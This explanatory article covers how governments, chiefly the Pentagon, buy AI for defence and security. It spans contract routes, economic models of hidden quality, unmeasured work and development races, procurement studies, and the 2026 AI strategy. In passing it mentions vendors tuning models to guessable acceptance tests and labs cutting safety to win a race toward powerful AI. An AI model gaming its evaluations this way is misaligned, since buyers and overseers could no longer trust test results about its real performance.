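# Commercial and social incentives in defence and security AI procurement, and their effect on safety

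## How governments buy AI for defence and security

Defence and security AI procurement is how armed forces, intelligence agencies, police forces and border agencies obtain artificial-intelligence systems, mostly from private companies. The products include software that finds vehicles in drone footage, cameras that match faces against a watchlist, autonomous drones, and language models for staff work. Because companies build these systems to sell, they have more reason to work on what the buyer's contract specifies and tests measure than on anything else. The same applies to safety properties, which are features that make harm less likely or less severe, such as a low false-alarm rate, robustness to unfamiliar data, or a reliable way to stop the system.

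### Buyers and sellers

The largest buyer is the US defence department, or Pentagon, which now uses the name Department of War. It commits more than $300 billion a year to goods, services and research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority*. Toh and Gledhill (2025), in *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe*, call AI "a sliver" of military spending, though a fast-growing one. They cite awards totalling up to $800 million to four companies for military uses of general-purpose models, and an Army plan to buy up to $10 billion of software from Palantir.

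Intelligence agencies buy, mostly in secret, tools for analysing imagery and communications. Police forces buy face-matching systems, number-plate readers and software that ranks people or places for police attention. Border agencies buy identity checks, sensor towers and risk scores for travellers and cargo. Police buyers far outnumber military ones. The United States alone has thousands of police forces, and a small one is unlikely to employ anyone who can evaluate a machine-learning model.

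Among the sellers, traditional contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman build weapons and add AI to them. Defence start-ups such as Anduril develop autonomous drones, often with investors' money, and then look for a military customer. Data-platform firms, of which Palantir is the best known, sell software that combines an organisation's records and sensor feeds for analysis. AI laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to general-purpose models built mainly for civilian customers. Specialist surveillance vendors such as Clearview AI sell mostly to police and border agencies. Legal categories do not always match these groups. US law gives special treatment to "nontraditional defense contractors", and GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, counts Microsoft as one.

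### One purchase from start to finish

Suppose an army wants software that marks vehicles in drone footage for an analyst to check. This is a decision-support system, meaning software that ranks, summarises or recommends for a person who formally decides. The offices described here are American, but most governments follow roughly the same steps.

The purchase begins with a requirement, a written statement of what the system must do and how the buyer will measure it. Commanders, who want something useful soon, describe the need, and requirements staff turn it into a document. Programme staff want funding. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) describes how they hurry to commit funds so that the budget does not go to another programme, and how the department often judges success by money spent. The same report puts the expected wait for a major programme's first usable capability at over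 12 years, during which soldiers make do with older equipment. That wait is the main argument for buying faster, and the argument is partly about safety.

The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* (November 2025) directs officials to publish an operational problem and let companies propose solutions. It also directs them to favour equipment that arrives sooner, even when it misses some requirements. *Bridging the AI / Acquisition Divide* (Cooke, Roberts and Arendt, 2023) had already urged buyers to state problems rather than specifications, arguing that vendors often understand the government's AI requirements better than the government does.

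The portfolio acquisition executive, who runs a group of related programmes, has the most power over what follows. *From DAS to WAS* (2025), a summary by the law firm Covington of the memo behind the reform, says the executive decides cost, schedule and performance, with speed as the priority, and supervises the contracting officers. The executive also sets up a council that can trade away requirements and waive technical standards not required by statute. The Air Force has named such executives for all 17 of its portfolios. A draft of the memo, quoted by Breaking Defense (2025), tied their extra pay to "capability delivery time, competition, and mission outcomes".

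The next step is the tender, in which the government invites companies to bid. A contracting officer, who has legal authority to commit the government, writes the terms and runs the competition. The officer succeeds by making a timely award that survives a legal protest from the losing bidder. The officer must also turn a phrase like "responsible AI" into a selection criterion, and Cooke and colleagues concede that ambiguity makes this hard.

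A selection official chooses the winning vendor using the published criteria, while the vendor's managers answer to their own company for revenue and profit. The form of payment determines who bears the cost if the model performs badly. *Rethinking the Role of a Systems Integrator for Artificial Intelligence* (Rebesco and Manganiello, 2024) reports that, as of 2024, most contracts paid a fixed price or paid for time and materials, with the model as the deliverable, so the government paid to retrain or replace a model that performed badly. Rebesco and Manganiello founded Striveworks, an AI vendor with a financial interest in who bears that cost. Cooke and colleagues prefer milestone payments and contracts the government can exit. According to Covington, the 2025 memo ordered new guidance on rewards for early delivery and penalties for delay, which also gives the vendor a financial reason to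 deliver quickly.

Developmental testing looks for design flaws while engineers can still fix them cheaply. Operational testing puts realistic users in realistic conditions, and is the main chance to validate a system, which means checking that it does what its users need in the setting where they will use it. The programme office and the vendor run most of the early tests, military test organisations run the later ones, and a central Pentagon office, whose staff the department has cut, oversees some of them. A tester's professional standing depends on finding faults, but the Pentagon's strategy now puts testing staff under the direct supervision of portfolio executives, who have a reason to deliver early. Vendors also offer to test their own models. Cooke and colleagues accept this for automated checks but want a separate contract with a third party in most other cases.

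Fielding is the decision to give the system to its users. The service's leaders and the portfolio executive make this decision, usually under pressure from commanders who have waited years. A failure at this stage can result from a mistake made long before. The Army had Microsoft adapt a commercial augmented-reality headset for close combat and bought nearly 10,000 units of the first two versions. The headsets fell short of soldiers' needs, and GAO reports that they will go into storage. Toh and Gledhill trace part of the problem to the requirement. An inspector general found that officials had never defined the minimum level of user acceptance. The Army has made three attempts since 2018 and still has no operational headset.

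Once the system is in service, someone should monitor how it performs. A model that finds vehicles in one season or region may do worse in the next, and an enemy will try to make it fail. Rebesco and Manganiello note that basic camouflage can degrade an AI system within days, at a cost of hundreds of dollars. The programme office decides whether to pay for monitoring but gets little credit for it, since a drop in accuracy in the third year reflects badly on the people who delivered on time in the first. In 2023 Cooke and colleagues called deployment, adoption and refinement "the most neglected areas in AI procurement". One part of the 2025 reform may help: the draft memo kept portfolio executives in post for at least four years, whereas programme managers had often left after two or three, so more of them will still be there when faults appear.

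At renewal, the programme office extends the contract, enlarges it or holds a new competition. Keeping the same supplier is the easy choice because switching takes time that the office has promised to save. If the army's data, training and procedures have grown around one product, the army can become dependent on its supplier because switching is slow or costly, a problem known as vendor lock-in. To counter this, the 2025 memo requires at least two qualified sources for critical parts of a programme, unless an official waives the rule.

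### The contract routes

Most US defence purchases go through ordinary competition under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's general rules for buying. The agency publishes what it wants, companies bid, and officials score the bids against stated criteria. Where competition is weak, a 1962 law can require the seller to provide cost data and certify that they are accurate, complete and current. If the data are defective, the government can recover money. In October 2025, the requirement applied to contracts above $2 million, and both chambers of Congress had bills to raise that threshold to $10 million.

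A commercial item is a product that US law treats as sold on the open market. Its seller does not have to disclose certified costs, because other customers are assumed to have kept the price in check. Congress has broadened the category to include products "of a type" that the public uses. Toh and Gledhill doubt that the label fits Palantir's licences for the Maven Smart System, which helps commanders analyse imagery and sensor data, or Anduril's underwater drones for the Navy. Both companies can point to civilian software or off-the-shelf parts in their products. Buying commercial products lets the Pentagon avoid the cost and delay of developing its own versions, and its strategy makes them the default.

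An other transaction agreement is a US contract form exempt from many ordinary procurement rules, used for prototypes and follow-on production. The two sides start from what GAO calls a "blank sheet of paper" and negotiate everything. The Pentagon may use one for a prototype if any of four conditions holds:

- at least one nontraditional contractor or nonprofit research institution takes part (to a significant extent, according to DAU's *Contracting Cone*, the official guide);
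- all the significant participants are small businesses or nontraditional contractors;
- industry bears a set share of the cost;
- a senior official approves the deal because of exceptional circumstances.

If the Pentagon competitively awards a prototype project under an other transaction agreement and the prototype succeeds, it can give the same company the production contract without further competition. These agreements attract firms that would never build an accounting system just for government work, but they also weaken oversight of costs. GAO examined 18 weapon systems that began under such agreements and found plans to move ten of them to standard contracts for production, partly so that the government could see what the contractor was spending. Use of these agreements has grown about tenfold since 2016. MITRE's *Expanding Other Transaction Authority* (2026) reports that recent directives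 on commercial buying and other transactions also aim to have companies bear as much as possible of the cost of developing and testing new technology.

The "middle tier" is another kind of fast route. It governs a programme's schedule and reviews but not its form of contract, so a programme can use an ordinary contract or an other transaction agreement. Its rapid-prototyping branch aims to demonstrate a working capability in an operational environment within five years. Its rapid-fielding branch aims to start production within six months and finish fielding within five years. The route suits mature technology, but GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that some programmes had entered it with technology that was not ready. Software has its own pathway, for which a March 2025 directive made other transaction agreements the default.

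### A market with one large buyer

Defence suppliers get almost none of the feedback that phone manufacturers use to improve their products, which comes from millions of customers a year deciding whether to switch brands. The Pentagon is almost the only customer for a large weapon system, which economists call a monopsony, and allied governments tend to follow its choices. It buys a given kind of system once every few years. There are also few sellers. According to the Pentagon's strategy, there were 51 prime contractors after the Cold War and there are five now.

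Vendors therefore compete hard for a contract but face little competition once it is awarded. Rebesco and Manganiello argue that a vendor has little reason to keep improving a product when the next contest is five years away, and that many of the people involved on both sides will have changed jobs by then. They think attracting more start-ups would not fix this, because it adds competition only before the award. They propose that models compete continuously, with vendors paid for each result used, an arrangement that would suit their own company.

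A sole buyer can also set terms that every supplier must meet. The Pentagon, for example, can require every bidder for a targeting system to supply a measured error rate, and if it does not, probably no other customer will. It has less power over general-purpose language models, because it is one important customer among many and the few laboratories that make them can survive without its business. Civilian customers pay for most of the improvement in these models, and the Pentagon in effect benefits without paying for it.

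### Counting errors

Many of these systems give each face, vehicle or message a score and report an alert or match when the score is above a set level, called the threshold. A false positive is an incorrect alert or match. A miss is a real case that the system fails to flag. Precision is the share of alerts or matches that are correct.

In an invented example, 100,000 faces pass a camera and 10 of them belong to people on a watchlist. The operator can choose between two settings.

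| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of listed people detected | 90% | 70% |
| Share of other people wrongly flagged | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| True alerts | 9 | 7 |
| Misses | 1 | 3 |
| False positives | about 100 | about 10 |
| Precision | about 8% | about 41% |

At the looser setting, roughly eleven of every twelve alerts are wrong, even though the system is right about 99.9% of the faces it scans. This is because people who are not on the list outnumber those who are by about 10,000 to one. Raising the threshold removes nine-tenths of the false positives but adds two misses. Whether that is a good trade depends on what follows an alert and who is on the list. Two more misses matter more if the list holds suspected bombers than if it holds people with unpaid fines.

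Precision also depends on what share of the crowd is on the list. At a checkpoint where 1,000 of the 100,000 people are on it, the same software at the looser setting gives 900 true alerts and 99 false ones, a precision of 90%. A vendor's precision figure therefore means little without the test conditions.

### Two meanings of "safety"

Engineers who build aircraft, reactors or munitions call a system safe when the whole of it, including its operators and procedures, does not cause unacceptable accidental harm in use. They list the hazards, estimate how likely and how severe each one is, and add protections until a responsible official accepts the remaining risk. In this sense, a missile that explodes in storage is a safety failure, but one that destroys its intended target is not. AI laboratories mostly apply the word to a model. They test whether it refuses dangerous requests, resists misuse,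 behaves as its developers intend and stays under human control, and they do so before they know every setting in which customers will use it. A system can be safe in one sense and unsafe in the other. A language model that refuses all talk of explosives may pass the laboratory's test but endanger a bomb-disposal team that needs an answer. A targeting aid with a known error rate and a dependable off switch may satisfy the engineer but support a strike that the laboratory would not have allowed.

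## Why buyers can end up with less safety than they want

Safety, in either sense of the word, takes a vendor time and money, and the buyer often cannot tell whether the vendor has spent them. Economists have several explanations for why such a buyer gets less safety than it is willing to pay for, even when nobody lies or breaks a contract. The remedy depends on which explanation fits a given purchase.

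### Quality the buyer cannot see

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) describes a used-car market in which owners know the quality of their cars, but buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at 1.5 times its quality. Every car is therefore worth more to a buyer than to its owner, and if both sides had the same information, owners would sell to buyers.

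In Akerlof's market, nobody buys a car. At a price of 1, only owners whose cars are worth less than 1 to them will sell, so the average car on offer has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer. If the price falls to 0.75, the owners of the better cars withdraw, and a buyer will pay only about 0.56. At any price p, average quality is p/2, and the average car is worth only three-quarters of p to a buyer.

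A similar gap exists between an AI vendor and a defence buyer. A vendor that has tested its vehicle detector in snow, in dust and against camouflage knows how often it fails there, while a buyer who has watched a demonstration on clear footage does not. If the buyer cannot tell this product from a rival's untested one, it will pay the same for both, and the careful vendor cannot recover the cost of testing. The market will probably carry on at a lower average quality rather than vanish as Akerlof's does, because a programme office has a budget it wants to commit. Vendors also decide how good to make their products, whereas Akerlof's owners cannot change their cars. Akerlof remarks that where buyers judge by an average, most of the reward for good quality goes to sellers as a group, which gives each seller a reason to supply something worse.

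This argument depends on one side knowing more than the other. If neither side can tell good cars from bad, both value each car as average, and trade resumes. Buyers and vendors of AI can easily be in this position, because a vendor that has never tested its system in snow doesn't know how often it fails there either. Requiring vendors to disclose test results would not help, since there would be none to disclose. The buyer would have to give someone a reason to run the test.

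The problem also eases when sellers can prove quality. Akerlof lists guarantees, which leave the risk with the seller; brand names, which let disappointed customers retaliate by buying less later; and licences. Lecture notes from MIT describe a "full disclosure principle" that is roughly the inverse of his result. If proving quality costs little, sellers of the best goods do so. Buyers then think worse of everyone who stays silent, so the next-best sellers disclose too, until almost all of them have. For an AI model, this requires a test that both sides trust, but field experiments have found that an auditor's verdict can depend on who pays the auditor.

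### Work that the contract does not measure

Even a buyer who inspects carefully will measure some properties better than others. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines what happens when pay depends on the measurable ones. In its model, an agent divides effort among several tasks. The buyer benefits from all of them but can measure only some, often imprecisely. It pays a fixed sum plus a bonus that rises in proportion to each measured result. The agent dislikes risk, and in the version most relevant here, the burden of work depends on total effort, so an hour spent on one task makes an hour on another more burdensome.

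In one of their examples, a client hires a home builder. The client can measure whether the builder finishes on time but cannot measure attention to detail, without which the job is worth nothing. If the client offers a bonus for finishing on time, the builder puts all their effort into that. The best contract of this kind therefore pays a fixed fee with no bonus, even if the builder does not mind risk.

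Their more general result covers cases where the two tasks compete less completely. Suppose the customer can measure only task 1 and the agent is indifferent to risk. The best bonus rate for task 1 is then

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are what the customer gains from a little more effort on tasks 1 and 2. The fraction comes from the agent's costs and is the amount of effort on task 2 displaced by each extra unit of effort on task 1. So the bonus should equal the value of the extra measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces, and it should be zero if the unmeasured work is valuable enough.

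In an AI contract, the delivery date and the detection rate on an agreed test set are easy to measure, but robustness to unfamiliar data is harder. Rewards for early delivery, such as those the Pentagon's 2025 reform called for, will draw effort away from robustness unless the contract measures it too. A gunshot-detector contract that sets a target for missed gunshots but none for false positives gives the vendor a reason to lower the detection threshold. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who gave her pupils answers to the state test in 1989 to improve her performance rating. A vendor can get a similar effect without cheating by tuning its model to an acceptance test whose contents it can guess.

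The argument is weaker when work on one task also improves another. If engineers can use the same varied test images to improve both accuracy and robustness, then paying for accuracy also buys some robustness, and the bonus given by the formula is larger. The argument is also weaker when the buyer can check quality, which Holmstrom and Milgrom use to explain why commercial building contracts often reward punctuality but home-renovation contracts rarely do. The buyer can also split the work, paying one agent a bonus for the measurable tasks and another a fixed fee for the rest. For AI, that would mean hiring a separate tester.

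In their model, Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the agent will do a certain amount of good work without a bonus, because people take some pleasure in working. This assumption suits a builder better than a company, since a firm under pressure from investors may do less good work without one. A fixed fee might then get the buyer a system that is both late and fragile, so the model is a weak reason for dropping delivery bonuses unless something else keeps the vendor working.

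### Races between vendors

Buyers often choose whoever delivers first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this kind of race between laboratories trying to build the first very powerful AI, and suggests that the model could apply to other technologies where coming first brings a large advantage.

In the model, each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project then succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. The larger μ is, the more the race depends on capability rather than on cutting safety. The teams also have a level of enmity, e, which ranges from 0, where a team does not mind a rival succeeding, to 1, where it finds that as bad as a disaster.

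Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that trims its safety slightly becomes a little more likely to win, but it also adds some risk in the cases where it would have won anyway. These effects balance when each of n teams sets its safety at μ/(en), or at 1 if that figure is above 1. Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ set at 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

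| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More rivals and more enmity raise the risk here. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that public information about capabilities raises it too, because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. This is in tension with the remedy for hidden quality, which is to give buyers more information. A public leaderboard during a competition would give the buyer information about the products, but it would also let rivals see each other's capabilities.

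If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, every team chooses full safety once skill matters enough (μ is at least en). Adding rivals can also lower the risk instead of raising it. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones cut safety, and if μ is high, having many teams makes one of these weak teams less likely to win.

The model fits defence procurement only in part. As in the model, the winner can gain a large prize, here the production contract that can follow a successful prototype. But in the model a disaster is as bad for the winner as for everyone else, whereas a vendor may bear very little of the harm from its product, so real vendors are more tempted to skimp on safety than the model's teams are. Safety also never improves a team's score in the model, but a buyer can write a tender in which it does. Finally, the model treats delay as harmless. Delay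 does harm soldiers waiting for equipment, and for them a slower race with safer products could be the worse outcome.

### One vendor's arithmetic

A simple invented case puts these pressures in money. A vendor can spend $1m on testing before it bids. Testing would cut the chance of a $50m failure from 10% to 4%. The vendor earns $10m if it wins, wins half the time, and bears 5% of any loss. Its expected profit is

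w(M − λpL) − c

where w is the chance of winning, M the margin, λ the vendor's share of the loss, p the chance of failure, L the loss and c the cost of testing.

| | With testing | Without testing |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from failure | $2m | $5m |
| Vendor's share of that loss | $0.1m | $0.25m |
| Margin after that share | $9.9m | $9.75m |
| Half of that, for the chance of winning | $4.95m | $4.875m |
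| Cost of testing | $1m | none |
| Expected profit | $3.95m | $4.875m |

The vendor is $925,000 better off if it skips the tests. But if it wins the contract, testing would cut the expected loss by $3m, of which $2.85m would have fallen on the buyer. The example doesn't assume that the vendor is dishonest or careless.

Testing would be profitable for the vendor if it raised the chance of winning from 50% to about 59%. The buyer can create that advantage by scoring test results, provided it can tell good tests from bad. Testing would also be profitable if the vendor bore about two-thirds of the loss. On a contract with a $10m margin, that share would be over $33m, which a start-up could not pay and a large firm would probably refuse to accept. If the vendor could delay the $1m of testing until it had won, bearing one-third of the loss would be enough, because it would no longer risk the money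 on a losing bid.

### What a large buyer can do

The buyer in this example could also refuse any bid without test results. The vendor would then test, because it would make a profit of $3.95m if it did and nothing if it didn't. It might raise its price to restore its old profit, but the increase needed would be $1.85m, which is less than the buyer saves.

Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) argue more broadly in *AI Governance through Markets* that buying standards can govern an industry alongside regulation. They describe the US military as the world's largest single customer, with a budget of $916 billion (which covers pay and operations as well as purchases). Its rules for suppliers cover design, development, testing and delivery, and foreign firms follow them to enter the market. Their closest model for AI is the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification, which sets three levels of protection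 and requires suppliers to prove they comply. They also point to Walmart and Apple, whose terms shape labour conditions and product quality among their suppliers.

Their argument challenges the weakest assumption in each of the models above. Mandatory tests with published results give buyers information about quality. Measuring more of a supplier's work leaves less of it unrewarded. And if every bidder must meet the same minimum, none can win by going below it.

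Tomei and colleagues offer thinner evidence. They credit NASA's strict procurement rules with advances in aerospace reliability during the Apollo programme, but they do not compare Apollo with a programme that had looser rules. They say NASA's framework rests on the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which took effect only in 1984, more than a decade after the last Moon landing. The cybersecurity certification concerns how well a contractor protects information, which is easier to check than whether a model will recognise a vehicle it has never seen. Tomei and colleagues concede that the field still needs generally applicable measures of AI safety, that the cost of compliance can keep firms out, and that market forces alone cannot adequately protect the public.

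Repeat business is the other reason for optimism. A vendor that expects to sell to the Pentagon for decades could lose future sales after a failure, on top of its share of the loss. In the invented case, testing is profitable for the vendor if a failure would also cost it about $31m in future profit, roughly three times the margin on the contract. That is a plausible sum for a large supplier. But the buyer has to notice the failure, trace it to the vendor, and be willing to go elsewhere. If it does so only half the time, the future profit at stake has to double to about $62m. Vendor lock-in further weakens the threat of losing the buyer's business.

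### Evidence from Pentagon contracts

Some of these claims can be checked against real purchases. Since 2001, US agencies have had to advertise most contracts expected to exceed $25,000 on a central website, while advertising smaller ones there is optional. Carril, Gonzalez-Lira and Walker (2026) used this rule as a natural experiment in *Competition under Incomplete Contracts and the Design of Procurement Policies*. Contracts just above and just below $25,000 should be much alike, so a sudden change in results at that point is probably an effect of the advertising. They studied about 86,000 competitive contracts worth $10,000 to $40,000 from the Pentagon, Walker's employer, for fiscal years 2015 to 2019.

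The share of contracts advertised rose from about 30% just below the line to 50% just above it. Carril and colleagues estimate that advertising a contract brought in about 60% more bids and cut the price by 6%. They also estimate that it made delivery worse, raising the probability of a cost overrun by 7% and of a delay by 8%. Their detailed estimates suggest that these two figures are percentage points, which would be a large increase for overruns, since only about one contract in ten in the sample had one.

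The harm came almost entirely from the most complex quarter of purchases, such as medical services and running buildings. For simple goods like fuel and timber, Carril and colleagues found lower prices and no clear decline in delivery. They calculate that advertising nearly all simple purchases and few complex ones would save the Pentagon $104 million a year.

Carril and colleagues also looked for the cause, and their test helps to separate the models. If competition makes firms cut corners, as in a race, the same firm should do worse on advertised contracts than on others. If the problem is hidden quality, as in Akerlof's model, advertising should bring in different and weaker firms. Among firms with enough contracts to compare, advertising raised the share of contracts with overruns by 7.6 percentage points. When the researchers compared each firm only with itself, the effect shrank to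 2.2 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero, even though the number of rival bids rose by almost as much as before. They conclude that worse firms were winning. This favours Akerlof's explanation, but the margin of error on the 2.2 points runs from about −3.5 to +8, so some corner-cutting could have gone undetected.

Coviello and Mariniello's study of Italian auctions, which Carril and colleagues discuss, found that a similar advertising rule brought more bids and lower prices with no effect on delays. The auctions excluded unusually low bids, which may have removed the firms most likely to perform badly. They also averaged about 36 bidders before any increase from the rule, compared with 3.5 in the American sample, so extra competition may have mattered less.

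There are good reasons not to apply the American result directly to AI. The sample leaves out research and development and contains no major weapons. Officials nearly always took the lowest acceptable price, whereas a tender for an AI system usually scores quality too, and a prototype lets the buyer watch a vendor work before committing to production. The study measured overruns and delays, not safety, though Carril has found elsewhere that both go along with lower quality in large IT projects. But military AI is complex and hard to specify, like the purchases in this sample where the harm appeared. Inviting more start-ups to bid will probably lower prices, but whether it brings safer products depends on how well the buyer can judge them.

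### Evidence on reputation

The best support for the optimists comes from a utility company in central Italy that had awarded work on its power grid by price alone. It began to rate suppliers on the quality and safety of their earlier work, and announced that the rating would count towards future awards. A Bocconi University summary of the study gives the rating's weight as 25%. *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes* (Andreyanov, Decarolis and colleagues, 2023) reports that the share of audited items on which suppliers met the standard rose from 25% to 90%. Every supplier improved, the improvement lasted, and it cost the company almost nothing.

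*Past performance and procurement outcomes* (Decarolis, 2016), an earlier version of the study, allowed for some increase in prices. Even at the highest estimate of that increase, the scheme cost less than the lowest estimate of its benefit from fewer fatal accidents.

These results also bear on the worry about unmeasured work. The company scored 136 items, and compliance rose on all of them, though *Contractors' Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes*, another version of the study, reports larger gains on items with more weight. Suppliers followed the weights, but they did not neglect some audited items to improve others. Andreyanov and colleagues also found that the company's own service improved, which suggests that the suppliers were doing more than satisfying the auditors.

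An AI buyer would find this hard to copy. An inspector can visit a worksite and see whether the crew is following the safety rules, but to learn how often a model misses vehicles in service, someone has to find the vehicles it missed. The utility also bought the same kind of work repeatedly, so a bad rating soon cost a supplier money, while the Pentagon may buy a given kind of system only once in several years. The Pentagon does keep records of past performance for larger purchases, and as of May 2021, according to Carril and colleagues, officials had to collect them for information technology contracts above $1 million. But many AI purchases use other transaction agreements, which may not be subject to that requirement.

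Ratings could also shut out the new firms that the Pentagon wants to attract, because those firms have no track record. Butler, Carbone and colleagues (2020) tested this in a laboratory game in which suppliers competed on price and quality over several rounds. Some rating rules discouraged entry, but better-designed ones increased both entry and quality at no extra cost to the buyer.

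## What requirements and contracts ask vendors to deliver

On 9 January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed the Department of War's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), a six-page memorandum setting out what the Pentagon now intends to reward in an AI product. In it he orders the department to become "AI-first" and lists seven "pace-setting projects". One project, GenAI.mil, gives commercial language models to about three million military and civilian staff, and another, Agent Network, develops AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which runs the department's shared AI work, is responsible for carrying out many of the orders.

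Seven of the directives are relevant to what vendors build. The table gives the likely effect of each on a company that wants Pentagon business. These effects are inferred from what the Pentagon has decided to measure, and vendors may behave differently.

| What the Pentagon rewards | Vendors build more | Vendors build less |
|---|---|---|
| New models in service within 30 days of public release | Automated tests, quick installation | Checks that take over a month, long support for one stable version |
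| Deployment speed, reported monthly | Early demonstrations | Trials that need a large exercise or a change of season |
| Usage and mission impact | Convenience, features for a wide range of staff | Warnings, pauses, refusals to answer when unsure |
| "Objectivity" | Factual accuracy, records of how they tuned the model | Tests for bias against particular groups |
| Fewer non-statutory rules | Arguments for a waiver | Evidence that only those rules call for |
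| Modular interfaces | Documented connections, exportable data | Closed formats, parts that only the vendor can replace |
| "Any lawful use" | Military versions that rarely refuse | Usage limits and the software that enforces them |

### Speed of delivery

Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". He told the CDAO to agree a schedule with vendors that would let it deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release, and made this "a primary procurement criterion". The criterion concerns the vendor's ability to deliver on time, so officials may still hold back a model they distrust.

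Replacing models this quickly can help safety, because newer models often make fewer mistakes and a vendor that can replace a model within a month can also withdraw a faulty one in that time. But each replacement undoes some of the earlier validation. If a unit has set its alert threshold to suit one model's scores, someone has to measure the false positives and misses again with the next model, because the same threshold may give different results. An automated test can do part of this in a day, but a trial with soldiers in realistic conditions may take longer than the 30 days allow. Vendors will therefore put more work into the properties that an automated test can check.

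A scheme that President Trump ordered in June 2026 might give testers more time. According to Mondaq's *AI* (2026), developers may give government agencies access to some advanced models up to 30 days before wider release. If Pentagon testers shared that access, they could have 60 days instead of 30. But the scheme is voluntary and covers only models that cross a classified threshold for cybersecurity capability.

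The speed metrics apply the same pressure to projects. The CDAO had 30 days to define them, according to *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Lopez's official account of a speech Hegseth gave on 12 January. Hegseth said they would become the benchmarks for programmes across the department. Each pace-setting project also had to show senior officials its progress every month, with a first demonstration by its intended users within six months. Frequent demonstrations expose a bad idea before anyone has spent much on it. They also favour a vendor that can show something next month over one that wants more time for testing, such as checking whether its vehicle detector works in winter.

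In *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, its advice to contractors, the law firm Holland & Knight predicts that speed and readiness to integrate will matter as much as past performance. If so, the Pentagon will rely less on rating vendors' past work, a method that succeeded at the Italian utility.

### Usage as a measure of success

Hegseth launched GenAI.mil in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini, and in January he announced that xAI's Grok would be added. He also told the CDAO to create metrics for usage and mission impact, and said that decisions to fund or drop AI systems would rest "principally" on these metrics.

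Usage is a good measure because soldiers tend to abandon tools that waste their time, whatever the programme office reports. For example, Toh and Gledhill recount that an inspector general warned that the Army could waste up to $21.88 billion on an augmented-reality headset that soldiers might not want to use. A usage count from early trials would have given officials a reason to stop.

Some safety properties reduce usage. Suppose staff ask an assistant 1,000 questions a day. One version answers them all and gets 60 wrong. A more cautious version declines the 80 questions it is least sure of, 40 of which it would have got wrong, so it answers 920 and gets 20 wrong. The cautious version makes two-thirds fewer errors but gives 8% fewer answers. A vendor whose funding depends on the number of answers has a reason to ship the first version.

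A good measure of mission impact could correct for this, because wrong answers damage missions. But an assistant's contribution to a logistics plan is harder to measure than log-ins. If the impact figures are vague or late, officials will have to rely mainly on usage. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe this problem of unmeasured work.

### Objectivity and lawful use

The memorandum rules out models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers. Hegseth gave the CDAO 90 days, until 9 April, to set benchmarks for objectivity as another primary criterion. On 20 October, John Tenaglia, who directs contracting policy, sent buyers guidance on the same subject in the form of templates for language-model tenders and contracts. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that Tenaglia presented the templates as support for a 2025 executive order and a White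 House budget-office memo, so they are weak evidence that the CDAO carried out Hegseth's order.

The templates rely on documents rather than a test score. Vendors may have to supply model documentation, usage policies and a way for users to report suspect answers. For riskier uses, officials may also ask about training, evaluations and safeguards. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*, a vendor has 15 business days to reply to a written notice about an answer that seems to break the rules, and the Pentagon can treat failure to fix the problem as a breach of a material term. A buyer could use the same procedure for any dangerous error, such as a wrong drug dose in a medical summary.

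The executive order sets two standards, truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Truthfulness includes acknowledging uncertainty when reliable information is missing, which is close to a safety property and would reward the cautious assistant that a usage count penalises. Neutrality is harder to test. Toh (2025), in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, worries that vendors will cut back on testing for bias to avoid appearing political. He points out that models handle context less well in some languages other than English and can mistake innocent people for threats. Vendors would miss such faults if they stopped comparing error rates between groups.

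These rules may matter less for intelligence and combat than for office work. The executive order allows exceptions for national security. The budget-office memo only encourages agencies to apply its terms to national security systems, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*.

Hegseth's memorandum addressed usage limits, the conditions that vendors set on what customers may do with a model. It gave procurement officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. A LexBlog post on the memorandum noted that the Pentagon had not yet released the wording. But the policy reached large agreements before the deadline. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to run AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use". Vincent (2026),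 in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, notes that the agreements left out Anthropic, which was in dispute with the Pentagon over its usage limits.

Such a clause takes away the vendor's power to rule out a lawful task, which helps users such as bomb-disposal teams. It does not oblige the vendor to remove an off switch or conceal an error rate. But vendors often enforce their limits by training a model to refuse, and loosening that training for one purpose may weaken refusals that the military would want to keep. Holland & Knight suggest that companies may need separate civilian and military products. The military version would then benefit less from the millions of users who find faults in the civilian version.

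### Waivers and modular interfaces

The memorandum sets up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not imposed by statute. Hegseth's list of "blockers" includes security authorisations, contracting, and testing and certification. In his speech three days later, he said a team with these powers was already in place.
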